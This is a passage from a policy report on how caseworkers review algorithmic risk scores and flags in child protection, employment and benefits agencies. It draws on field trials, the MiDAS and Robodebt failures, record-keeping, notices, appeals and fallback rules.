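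Participants also see mistakes more often than many caseworkers would. The flight aid was wrong on 12 of 100 events, and the worst simulated chatbot on almost half of the questions. If an agency's software made one mistake in 200 cases, a caseworker might go for days without seeing one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect that people could become more deferential after long experience with reliable software. A caseworker could also learn from experience that the wage records are always late, or decide to stop using the tool. In a 14-week pilot of the Los Angeles chatbot, use tended to decline, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*.

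Jovchevski and colleagues would not call it automation bias when someone with an unreasonable workload follows a machine without checking. An agency whose reviewers are overloaded in this way needs to reduce caseloads before it pays for training.

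## How caseworkers use machine scores in working agencies

Laboratory tasks leave out quotas, supervisors and families, so some researchers have studied caseworkers on the job. Much of this work comes from child protection, where several US counties use risk scores to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A wrong decision can put a family through a traumatic, needless investigation or leave a child in danger. Researchers have also studied employment offices, which decide who gets help finding work and are more like the benefits offices that Benning deals with.

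### A trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a randomised trial that ran in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers went through the new reports, looked up each family's records and agreed on whether to send an investigator. They sent one in about 30% of cases.

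For some families, chosen at random, the team could also see a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score indicated the child's chance of entering foster care within two years, which was below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. A statistical model calculated it mostly from the family's past contact with child protection, and the workers already had access to nearly all of that information. The model did not use the new allegation, which someone had just read aloud to the team.

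The workers knew about this gap, and their training included examples of it. State law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and a low score. A child with a long history may score high, but the team shouldn't investigate if the new allegation doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. Consulting the score was optional, but teams wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

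Grimon and Mills judged the decisions by what later happened to the children, using hospital records that neither the teams nor the model's developers had.

| Outcome, starting 30 days after the report | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Urgent or emergency admissions per child | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Visits per child involving drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
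| Index of six kinds of harm | Average set at 0 | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Children in the worst 1% on the index | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. The fall in injuries, the headline figure, just misses this threshold, while the index just meets it. The researchers had registered the six kinds of harm in advance, but not the index or the analysis of the worst 1%. All six kinds of harm fell, but they tend to rise and fall together, so this is weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

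The teams seem to have achieved these results by choosing better among children with similar scores, rather than by following the score. They investigated no more families than before, and no more of the high-scoring children. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it hadn't. The children the teams did not investigate also suffered less harm later, although that result is only marginally significant.

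Notes from the meetings suggest why the score helped. When it was available, teams were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, with a similar increase for words such as "new" and "prior". Grimon and Mills think workers with the score needed less effort to piece together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion took at least 15 minutes.

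The results on race and income are less certain. Harm was already higher among Black, Hispanic and low-income children and among girls. The estimated gaps shrank by 50 to 80% when teams had the score, but none of these changes is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant combined result, which the researchers later traced to a fault in how their statistical software handled the calculation. They also found that teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children. That gap almost disappeared when teams had the score, but the trial included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared.

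The law did not allow a trial in which the score alone decided, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had automatically investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, children did slightly better when workers used the score than they would have under this rule, although the difference could be due to chance. The rule would also have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families. The findings therefore support keeping the workers more strongly on grounds of fairness than of safety.

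A milder rule would make an investigation compulsory at the highest score, 20. Among children with that score whom the teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams hadn't seen the score, but 0.1 above when they had. Workers who saw the score were already finding most of the children whom a compulsory rule would have caught.

### A trial in Pennsylvania

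The Colorado trial belongs to a research programme co-led by Rhema Vaithianathan, one of the tool's developers, so a second trial by other researchers is welcome. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) evaluated 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors there decide which cases need closer scrutiny, and some received a risk score with the usual case records.

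These supervisors did adjust their decisions towards the score. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children with the highest predicted risk and changed little for the others, and later reports of maltreatment fell. This is encouraging, but part of the fall could be because children in foster care were no longer at home for anyone to report. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities, but this doesn't show that disparities stayed the same.

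The county has also tried using a score to replace some human review. According to an undated LehighValleyNews.com article, *New AI tool helps Northampton Co*, a supervisor must approve every decision by a screener not to investigate a report. In a trial run, the supervisor ran these reports through the software and did not have to read the file if the score was between one and eight. This may not be the arrangement that Baron and colleagues tested. Skipping the file saves time, but if the screener and the software are both wrong, nobody will notice.

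### What caseworkers said in meetings

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses an unusual source, word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers deciding real cases. Douglas County, Colorado, filmed 52 team meetings soon after it introduced a tool much like the one in the Colorado trial. The 41 usable recordings covered 207 reports of maltreatment. The county randomly chose which teams could see a score.

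The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle, which is understandable because a middling score doesn't help much with a yes-or-no decision. When a score disagreed with their own view, they usually explained it away by arguing that the algorithm lacked context and gave too much weight to old records or particular risk factors. Such an objection could be right, for example if a family's earlier reports all concerned someone who has since moved out, but it could also be a convenient way to dismiss a warning.

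Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which caseworkers changed their decision because of a high score. They also found no principled resistance to the tool. The caseworkers seemed to accept the idea of scoring families but mostly decided as they would have without the scores.

The findings from the Douglas County recordings and the Colorado trial, where a similar score apparently made children safer, can both be true. A score that prompts someone to ask about a sibling may change the decision without anyone saying so, and a researcher looking for explicit changes of mind would miss it. The recordings also come from the first months of use, when caseworkers had little experience of when the score was right.

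The effects of risk scores look modest on a larger scale. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann 2024) compared 121 counties in eight states and found that tools used during investigations reduced confirmed findings of maltreatment by about 1%. That average doesn't show whether caseworkers avoided some false accusations or missed some real abuse.

### When the score was wrong

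Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a risk score at its child protection hotline since 2016. High and low scores set a default decision, which supervisors can override. They do so regularly, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a review by the county's human services department.

For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to display some incorrect scores, and researchers could later work out what those scores should have been. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that hotline workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval. Nobody had told the workers which scores were faulty, but they had the caller's account and could look through the family's records, so they probably noticed that the score didn't fit this information.

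The best field evidence that reviewers can correct a machine comes from a child abuse hotline, but how well they do so may depend on their experience. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) found in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that senior workers were far more likely than junior ones to send a report for investigation, even when the scores and other details were the same. Junior workers' decisions were closer to the scores. The senior workers may have noticed real dangers that their colleagues missed, or they may have had an older habit of investigating too much. If they were right, an agency that loses its experienced staff could lose much of its ability to catch errors, even if its override policy doesn't change.

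The workers and the score together may also have reduced racial gaps. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, found that differences between Black and white children in investigations and removals from home narrowed after Allegheny introduced the tool. Vaithianathan helped develop this tool as well.

### Swedish jobseekers and two measures of success

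Caseworkers at Sweden's public employment service generally made things worse when they departed from the algorithm's recommendations. The algorithm predicts how likely each jobseeker is to find work, and those with the poorest prospects are recommended for support programmes. Everyone else looks for work on their own. A caseworker, who usually has a little more information than the algorithm, meets the jobseeker remotely and makes the final decision.

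Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, studied these decisions using records from 2022. Jobseekers book a time slot without knowing which caseworker they will get, so the allocation is close to random, and she could compare caseworkers who followed the recommendations with those who often didn't. She used two measures because the service has two aims, to help the people most at risk of staying unemployed and to get as many people as possible into work. These aims can conflict because someone with very poor prospects may gain less from a programme than someone who needs only a little help.

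To measure need, she looked at how many of the people sent to search on their own found work. The share should be high if caseworkers had picked those who needed the least help. About 577 of every 1,000 found work, 1.3 percentage points below the 590 she estimates would have done so if caseworkers had always followed the algorithm. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm. On the second measure, caseworkers who departed more often from the recommendations had lower employment among their jobseekers overall.

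Bad guesses don't seem to explain all of this. Caseworkers had to record a reason when they rejected certain recommendations. When the reason they gave was that the person was likely to find work anyway, they did better than chance. Rambjer concludes that caseworkers were probably pursuing other aims as well.

Caseworkers may also have considered fairness between groups. The algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their job prospects justified, and caseworkers shifted some places to people born in Sweden. This seemed a reasonable way to correct a real bias, but it apparently helped neither group, since employment fell among the Swedish-born jobseekers and didn't change among the immigrants.

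The algorithm never made the final decisions, so these figures are estimates of what would have happened if it had. They depend more on the statistical method than results from a randomised trial would. They also leave out jobseekers who dealt with a local office because they needed a translator or had no electronic ID, for whom a conversation might add more.

### Predictions and blame in Fribourg

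A prediction can also change how caseworkers spend their time. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) analysed an experiment with 86 caseworkers and 3,183 jobseekers in the Swiss canton of Fribourg, using data from October 2013 to February 2014. After the first meeting, the caseworker wrote down how long she expected the jobseeker to be unemployed. An algorithm also made a prediction for every jobseeker, but displayed it in only a randomly selected half of the cases.

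The canton wanted caseworkers to find people at risk of long-term unemployment and help them early. The caseworkers learned from the predictions but put more effort into people who were likely to find work soon. They were more likely to arrange a second meeting with these jobseekers within a month. The jobseekers left unemployment faster as a result, but their later wages were no different.

Arni and Körtner suspect that the caseworkers were avoiding blame. Without a prediction, a supervisor can't easily tell whether a jobseeker stayed unemployed because the case was hard or because the caseworker did too little. If the file predicts 60 days and the jobseeker is still unemployed on day 90, the caseworker appears to have done too little, whereas a prediction of 300 days would protect her from blame. The effect was largest when the caseworker also expected a short spell of unemployment, which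 fits this explanation because she then had a realistic chance of meeting the prediction.

The shift in effort was measured in an experiment, but the motive was inferred from a model of how caseworkers behave. Supervisors in Swiss employment offices watch performance figures, but only 23% of caseworkers had written targets tied to them. The data are also more than a decade old. Still, the finding raises a concern for any agency that plans to measure reviewers against the software, because reviewers may respond more to being measured than to the software's advice.

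### How often workers override

How often caseworkers override machine scores varies widely. In 2015 the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that advisers at Poland's job centres, where some managers discouraged overrides, changed the algorithm's result in fewer than one case in 100. In Allegheny County, hotline workers disagreed with the score about a third of the time, according to Carnegie Mellon University research that the Associated Press reported in 2022. In a Swiss experiment published in 2006, caseworkers followed a tool's recommendations so rarely that giving them the tool made no significant difference to employment.

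None of these rates shows whether the overrides were right. Poland's rate probably reflects the managers more than the algorithm. The definition of an override also differs. A Polish adviser had to change a category the system had already assigned, while an Allegheny worker could disagree with a score simply by making a different decision.

In *From Satisficing to Artificing* (2021), Thomas Snow interviewed frontline public employees about how they used such tools. Most often, they combined the tool's output with their own judgement. The next most common response was to ignore it, and deference was rare. Interviews are weak evidence about deference, because few professionals will admit to deferring to a computer and some may not realise that they do. But his results fit the Douglas County transcripts of caseworkers talking to each other, in which ignoring the tool was also much more common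 than deferring to it.

### What the worker can add

Caseworkers defer to machine scores, ignore them and correct them, sometimes in the same office. Much of this variation comes from what workers know that the software leaves out. Hotline workers in Allegheny had heard the caller. The Colorado teams had the allegation itself, and the designers had deliberately limited the score to the family's history, so everyone understood that the teams were there to consider the allegation. In both places, a worker could have a specific reason to think a score was misleading.

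Workers are likely to ignore output they can't use, such as the middling scores in Douglas County. This can be sensible, but it becomes a problem when the habit extends to warnings they should check.

Caseworkers are likely to defer to scores most often when they have little information of their own or can't act on what they have. If a manager forbids changes, an adviser who knows that the algorithm has put someone in the wrong group will produce the same record as an adviser who never looked.

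The Swedish evidence does not fit this explanation well. Caseworkers had met the jobseeker and had discretion, yet their changes mostly did harm. Extra information helps only if it bears on the outcome, and a good impression in a remote meeting may be a poor guide to whether someone will find work. These caseworkers also had little chance to learn from their decisions, whereas a hotline worker may hear about a family again. The caseworkers did not keep the same jobseekers, and other offices or private contractors provided the help that followed, so they would seldom have found out which decisions had worked.

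### Food aid, permits and shutoffs

No published field trial seems to have tested how caseworkers use AI flags when deciding food aid, how permit officials use plan-checking software, or how utility employees respond to AI shutoff recommendations. Child protection is in some respects the nearest well-studied comparison, but it differs from these settings in ways that could easily change the result.

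The Colorado score made no recommendation, but Benning's software would produce "reduce or close", which her caseworker could accept. The Colorado teams also heard the new allegation in every case as a matter of routine. In Benning's case, the important fact is that her weekend job ended, and the caseworker learns this only if somebody asks. About five people discussed each Colorado family, whereas a single worker with ten minutes has no colleague there to say that the number looks wrong.

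A food aid agency could borrow the division of labour, though. The software could list Benning's past renewals, show the date of the wage record and mark the difference between the two income figures, without recommending what to do about it. The caseworker would then have the clear task of finding out what Benning earns now, which the software can't do.

The Fribourg result probably applies here as a warning about incentives. The payment error rate already gives caseworkers a reason to lean towards closing cases, and a flag that supervisors can see could strengthen that reason. The caseworker will look careless if she renews Benning's flagged case and an auditor later finds an overpayment. She could protect herself by closing flagged cases, or by demanding so many documents that some families give up. The Swiss caseworkers shifted their effort under mostly informal performance pressure,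 and a state that could lose millions of dollars over its error rate may apply much more pressure.

Human review seems more likely to catch an error in Rudd's permit. The official has all the drawings, knows how windows work and can check the software's measurement against another sheet. Hotline workers caught faulty scores under similar conditions, but a building official may have hundreds of separate checks to get through, and so has a reason to skip some where the software found no problem. Review seems less likely to help Halloran if the employee handling the shutoff sees only Halloran's balance and a "disconnect" instruction. That employee has no other information that would justify disagreeing, so the utility should expect the instruction to be followed unless it puts the medical certificate and last week's call on the same screen.

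An agency could test these guesses by showing caseworkers the flag in a randomly chosen half of cases, as Fribourg did with its predictions. It could then compare how many households in each half lost their aid and later either won an appeal or reapplied within two months and were found to have been eligible all along. Independent staff would also need to recheck a sample of approvals, since households that receive too much won't appeal.

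Such a trial needs more cases than the child protection studies had, because wrongful closures are fairly uncommon. If 4% of households wrongly lost benefits under the ordinary process and 5% did when caseworkers saw the flag, the agency would need about 6,700 cases in each half of the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large state could collect that many within a few months.

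## Records, notices and appeals

A claimant like Benning needs to know why the agency made a decision before she can challenge it, and a hearing officer can't check the agency's explanation unless the agency kept the evidence. Before using a system, an agency therefore has to document why it thinks the system is safe. In each case, it has to record what the software produced and what the worker did with it. It also has to count overrides, complaints and reversals over time, because what looks like one worker's mistake in a single file may be a fault that affects hundreds of people.

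### Before the agency uses a system

US federal agencies must complete an impact assessment before they deploy high-impact AI. In M-25-21, OMB lists what this written examination has to cover:

- the system's purpose and expected benefit, compared with the existing process
- the quality of the data, and whether they suit that purpose
- the possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties
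- when the agency will reassess the system, including after significant changes
- the costs and any expected savings
- the comments of an independent reviewer, who works for the agency but did not help develop the system
- the signature of the person who accepts the risk

The official who signs to accept the risk must receive the reviewer's comments. If the reviewer warned that the wage data run months late, that official can't later claim ignorance. But OMB doesn't require the agency to fix the problems the reviewer finds, and it sets no maximum error rate.

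Agencies must also test the system. If the vendor won't share its code, the agency can submit queries and study the answers, or give the vendor test cases to run. For Benning's software, staff could take 500 old renewals for which they had already confirmed the household's true income and count how many the software wrongly flagged.

The public sees little of this work. For each deployed high-impact use, OMB asks in its inventory instructions whether the agency has tested the system, assessed its impact and had it independently reviewed, and whether a fail-safe and an appeal process exist. Most of the questions are multiple choice, and an agency can answer yes to all of them without publishing the assessment, the error rate or the number of people who appealed.

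Missing records make it hard to tell whether a system works well, though complete records don't prove that it does. The Treasury's inspector general examined five deployed high-impact AI uses that help the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) select its workload. According to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026), two had no documented impact assessment and four had no documentation of data quality tests. Staff said they had checked the data and found them fit for use, and they may well have. But the internal web page for the database that supplied the data carried a warning not to rely on it in place of the source systems for operational decisions. Staff documenting the tests would have had to explain why that warning didn't matter. The IRS agreed to finish its impact assessments by November 2026.

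### The record of one decision

OMB's documents mostly concern whole systems. M-25-21 asks agencies to make their monitoring traceable "where possible", but it doesn't prescribe a record for each decision. A useful record of Benning's renewal might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Carla Benning, household of three; approved period ends July 31 |
| Documents received | Renewal form, July 2; two warehouse payslips, June |
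| Software | Income match, version 4.2, in use since June 1 |
| Data compared | Form: $1,900 a month. Wage database: $2,650 a month from two employers, January to March |
| Output | July 3: "Income mismatch, $750. Reduce or close" |
| What the worker saw | The output, both figures, the dates of the wage data, the form and the payslips |
| What the worker did | Phoned Benning on July 9; received her last payslip from the weekend job, dated April 18 |
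| Decision | Override; benefit renewed on income of $1,900 |
| Reasons | The wage data predate the end of the second job, and the payslip confirms it |
| Decided by | Merit worker's name and staff number, July 10, after 22 minutes |
| Follow-up | Told the data team that the wage record was out of date |

The record has to contain the figures themselves, not just a link to the database. The database might have been updated by the time of a hearing in October, and anyone who reran the comparison would find no mismatch and no explanation for the flag. The version number matters too, because the vendor may have changed the software by then.

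The record needs a separate line for what the worker saw, because this may differ from what the software used. Without it, nobody could tell later whether a mistake came from the information on the screen or from the worker.

The record should be as complete when the worker agrees with the software as when she disagrees, since cases where they agree are the most likely to end in an appeal. The software can fill in most of it. The worker would type only what she did, what she decided and why, which might take a couple of minutes. Managers could misuse the time stamp to push people to work faster, but without it, nobody could tell a 22-minute review from a 40-second one.

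Federal agencies must also decide which AI material to keep. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued in August 2026, makes this depend partly on whether the agency relied on the material to make a decision. Output that an agency saves in its own system and uses for official business is likely to be a federal record. Text that stays only on a vendor's platform may not be, so a contract should require the vendor to hand over the output for the case file.

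Under the same guidance, an agency may destroy an "intermediary" record once it has created the later record that draws on it. An official could apply that rule to an AI summary of an appeal once the written decision exists, but destroying the summary in a benefits case would be a mistake, because the claimant may need it to show what the decision-maker missed. The National Archives also tells agencies that their policies must protect the legal and financial rights of the people affected, which is a good reason to keep the summary. The guidance doesn't bind states, but they also have to decide whether to keep these summaries.

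The EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems that log events automatically, and requires the agencies that use them to keep the logs for at least six months. People can also ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in an adverse decision and the main elements of that decision. These duties mostly depend on the high-risk rules, which the EU has postponed. Six months could be too short for a benefits dispute that takes most of a year, and a log of the software's activity won't include a worker's phone call.

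### Patterns across many cases

An agency should count overrides, appeals, reversals and complaints by reason and by software version. Suppose workers override 2% of income flags in May because the wage data is old, then 9% in June for the same reason, after the agency installs version 4.2. No single override would look unusual, but the increase would give the data team a reason to check how the new version uses wage data.

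The override rate and the rate of successful appeals are more informative together. If workers seldom override the software but claimants win most of their appeals, the workers are probably missing errors. If overrides are common and successful appeals are rare, the software may be poor and the workers good at catching its mistakes. If both rates are low, the software may be accurate, or workers may be approving everything it decides and claimants may have given up. The agency would need to recheck some closed cases to find out.

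### What a notice has to explain

Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for support that lets adults with developmental disabilities live outside institutions. The state used a formula to turn an assessment of each person's needs into an annual budget. After it changed the formula in 2011, many budgets fell. The notices didn't adequately explain why, and the state claimed that the formula was a trade secret.

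The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued on behalf of the people affected. In K.W. v. Armstrong (2015), a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped the state from cutting budgets without adequate notice. The trial court ruled in 2016 that the state had violated due process. The state had to discard much of the data used to build the formula because the data were flawed. When it refused participants more money, it gave them no proper explanation and no written standards, and they often had no family member or guardian to help.

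Someone who knows only that her budget has fallen can't tell what to dispute. The assessor may have wrongly recorded that she can cook for herself, or the state may have given cooking less weight in its formula. She could correct the assessor's mistake with a letter from her doctor, but to dispute the weighting she would have to challenge the formula itself.

The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a similar problem in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had done the check, how it had reached the result. The court had already held in SCHUFA that a score can itself be a decision under EU data protection law, and the new case concerned the explanation that must accompany such a decision.

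The court held that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. National law can't simply let the company refuse.

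This kind of explanation suits Benning's case. If her caseworker couldn't reach her and the agency decided to cut her benefit, the notice could read:

> We plan to reduce your food aid by $180 a month from August 1. You reported earnings of $1,900 a month. For January to March, our software found earnings of $2,650 a month from Northside Warehouse and Dale's Catering in a state wage database. A caseworker tried to phone you on July 9. If you have left either job, you can call us or send us your last payslip from it, and we will correct our figures. If you disagree with our decision, you have 90 days to ask for a hearing. We can tell you where to get free legal help.

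The $180 comes from SNAP's benefit formula, which disregards 20% of earnings and generally reduces the benefit by 30% of what remains ($750 × 0.8 × 0.3). Housing costs could change the figure.

The most useful words in the notice are probably "January to March", because they let Benning see the mistake at once. The shorter "Your income has changed" would leave her guessing which income the agency meant. The mention of software helps her less, though it may help a legal aid lawyer who has seen five similar letters that week.

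A notice based on a statistical score is harder to write because dozens of facts may each have raised the score slightly. The agency could name the few that mattered most, but it would still need evidence for the cut itself.

### Why an agency might rely on appeals

OMB memo M-25-21 requires federal agencies to offer people affected by AI-enabled decisions "timely human review" and a chance to appeal negative effects, "when appropriate". It doesn't explain when an appeal would be inappropriate. An agency may adapt an existing appeals process and should avoid burdening people unnecessarily, but the memo sets no deadline and doesn't require the agency to delay acting on its decision while an appeal is pending. The memo also creates no rights for the public, so a claimant refused an appeal would have to rely on the law governing the programme.

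If everyone can appeal, an agency might reasonably ask why staff should check cases beforehand. Appeals direct staff time to disputed decisions, and claimants often know things the agency doesn't. This can work well for someone like Rudd, with a delay of perhaps two weeks. He can read a list of defects, see that the software measured the glass, and ask an official to look at the other sheet.

The argument depends on people being able to notice a wrong decision, understand it and wait for a correction. Two large government systems show what can happen when many people can't.

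### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to find people who had supposedly lied to get benefits. Michigan Advance, citing an advocacy group, reports that the system treated any discrepancy in the data, however minor, as potential fraud and gave people ten days to respond. The agency then demanded roughly five times what it had paid them in benefits.

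Averaging caused many of the discrepancies. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in January, lost her job and claimed benefits for the rest of the quarter. Averaging her wages over 13 weeks gives $500 a week, so she appears to have worked while claiming. By May 2017, the agency had overturned 6,872 fraud findings in cases with some staff involvement, and averaging was a factor in 72% of them, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

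Michigan's unemployment agency eventually reviewed all the unappealed fraud findings from those two years. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency made the finding | Cases nobody appealed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
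| All | 62,784 | 70% |

The better-known figure of 93% comes from the first 20,000 or so software-only cases that the Michigan Talent Investment Agency reviewed (Associated Press, 2017). Both figures refer to findings of fraud. According to the agency, most of the people whose findings it reversed had received money they weren't entitled to, but hadn't intended to cheat. The agency had an interest in saying this, but even if it's true, owing $300 because of a mistake is very different from owing $300 plus a fraud penalty.

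Prior review didn't solve the problem, since 44% of the findings in cases that had gone to an investigator were still wrong. Investigators may have received harder cases than the software handled alone, so the gap between their 44% error rate and the software's 85% doesn't measure how much they helped.

Only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, ended in an appeal. Appealing did not necessarily stop the agency from collecting. In December 2014, Grant Bauserman received notices claiming he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. It returned his money only after declaring its findings void on September 30, 2015. Teddy Broe, another claimant, missed his chance to protest. He later told the agency that its messages had never reached him. Both accounts appear in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

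In August 2015, the agency stopped letting software decide fraud cases, but it took another two years to finish its review. It agreed to refund $20.8 million. By then, people had suffered penalties and wage garnishments, and the state had dropped criminal charges against 186 of them, according to the Associated Press. The refund averages about $470 per reversed case, though many people had probably paid nothing and others had paid thousands.

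Bauserman and others also sued for damages. The agency argued that they already had remedies under the state's unemployment law, but the Michigan Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that those remedies were inadequate for people who said the state had taken their property without meaningful notice or a chance to be heard. The state settled for $20 million in October 2022, seven years after it stopped the practice. The State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) notes that an earlier ruling had limited the potential class to people from whom the agency first collected money on or after March 9, 2015. By then, the agency had been using the system for about 17 months.

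### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake with tax data. Welfare payments depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual totals, which the software divided by 26. If a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then stopped working and claimed benefits, the software would assign her A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those in which she had earned nothing.

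Before the scheme, staff investigated about 20,000 such discrepancies a year. With automation, the government sent about 20,000 letters a week. Recipients had to disprove the averages, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the payslips, the government could base a debt on the average.

Some people appealed, and some of them won. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The department neither challenged his ruling in a higher division of the tribunal nor changed its method. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily find out that someone had already won on the same point.

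The department could also end a case by dropping the debt. When Madeleine Masterton went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with little to decide. The government conceded in November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato. The government had taken her tax refund towards a debt of about A$2,750, which fell to A$1.48 when officials used her actual fortnightly earnings.

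The court that approved a class settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government agreed to refund the money and pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, after a royal commission had shown how much officials knew about the scheme's legal problems, it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

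As in Michigan, some people with unlawful debts had in fact been overpaid. But the method stayed in use for another 32 months after a correct tribunal decision in 2017. An agency that wants appeals to replace prior review therefore has to do more than obey each ruling. When an appeal exposes a faulty rule, someone must have the job of finding everyone else it affected, including those who never complained.

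### Why few appeals don't mean few mistakes

People may not appeal because the letter went to an old address, the explanation made no sense, or they no longer have a payslip they need as evidence. They may also be ill, ashamed of being accused, or afraid of making things worse. If the sum is small, an appeal may not seem worth the effort.

At the invented agency described earlier, reviewers catch half of the software's errors and let through 5,700 closures a month, 300 of them wrong. If 30 of those 300 households appeal and all of them win, the agency will reverse about 0.5% of its closures. A manager could truthfully report that 99.5% of closures stood, even though more than 5% were wrong.

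In Michigan, judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions in the year to September 2016. The agency's own review reversed 70% of the older fraud findings that nobody had appealed. These were different kinds of cases from different periods, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to assume that a decision is correct because nobody appealed it.

A better check is to have independent staff review a random sample of closures that nobody appealed. In the invented agency, a sample of 300 would probably include about 14 mistakes. At 25 minutes per closure, the review would take 125 hours, a small amount of work to find out whether the appeal figures are meaningful.

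### Paying benefits during an appeal

Goldberg v. Kelly requires a hearing before welfare payments stop, and many benefit programmes let people keep their payments while they appeal. Continued payments shift the cost of a slow decision to the state, which gives it a reason to decide quickly. Without them, if Benning's food aid fell by $180 a month and the state took 60 days to decide her appeal, she would have to find about $360 for groceries in the meantime.

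SNAP offers this protection only to households that request a hearing within the period given in the notice, usually at least ten days, and whose approved period has not ended. Benning is at renewal. She can still appeal after July 31, but her old benefit won't continue, so the phone call before the decision matters more to her than the appeal.

Households that lose their appeals generally have to repay the benefits they received while appealing. This discourages people from appealing just to keep receiving benefits, but it may also deter people who are right but unsure. The notice should state the risk in dollars. "If you lose, you may owe us up to $360" is easier to weigh than a warning about "overissuance". Agencies also have to bear some of the cost of benefits paid during appeals to ineligible people who can't repay them, and can estimate that cost from past appeals.

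Continuing benefits would have done little for most people affected by MiDAS, because the agency was usually reclaiming money from a period of unemployment that had ended. The equivalent protection for them is to stop all collection, including from wages and tax refunds, until someone has decided the dispute. Bauserman would then have kept his refund in June 2015. Halloran would need the utility to suspend Thursday's shutoff as soon as she disputes it, because her husband's oxygen machine needs power that night and a refund or apology next month would come too late.

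## Manual fallback when the system is wrong or unavailable

An appeal can correct a decision only if the agency can still make decisions. If Benning's agency discovers that its income match is producing false mismatches, or that the software won't start, staff have to handle that day's cases some other way. Four arrangements can help, and agencies need to plan for each separately.

| Arrangement | What it does | How it might work for Halloran |
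|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Puts the system or the case in the least harmful state when something goes wrong | Her shutoff order expires if the billing system can't confirm the debt that day |
| Stop control | Lets a person halt the system | A supervisor freezes all of Thursday's shutoffs |
| Opt-out | Lets one person choose to have staff handle her case | She asks for an employee to manage her account |
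| Manual process | Lets staff make the same decisions without the system | Employees check accounts against a saved list of payments and medical certificates |

A stop button does little for Benning if nobody can renew her food aid once the system is off. Yet most of the rules concern the software rather than the staff who would have to take over its work.

### What the rules require

In memo M-25-21, OMB requires federal agencies to give high-impact AI a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". An agency that has never built fail-safes could argue that it has no existing practice of using them. OMB's 2024 memo required a fail-safe for decisions that needed extra human oversight but couldn't wait for a person to intervene. That rule covered fewer situations but left agencies less room to avoid providing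 a fail-safe.

The EU AI Act is also vague about backup. *Article 15* in the European Commission's text requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". A developer could install a second server without considering who would process claims if both failed.

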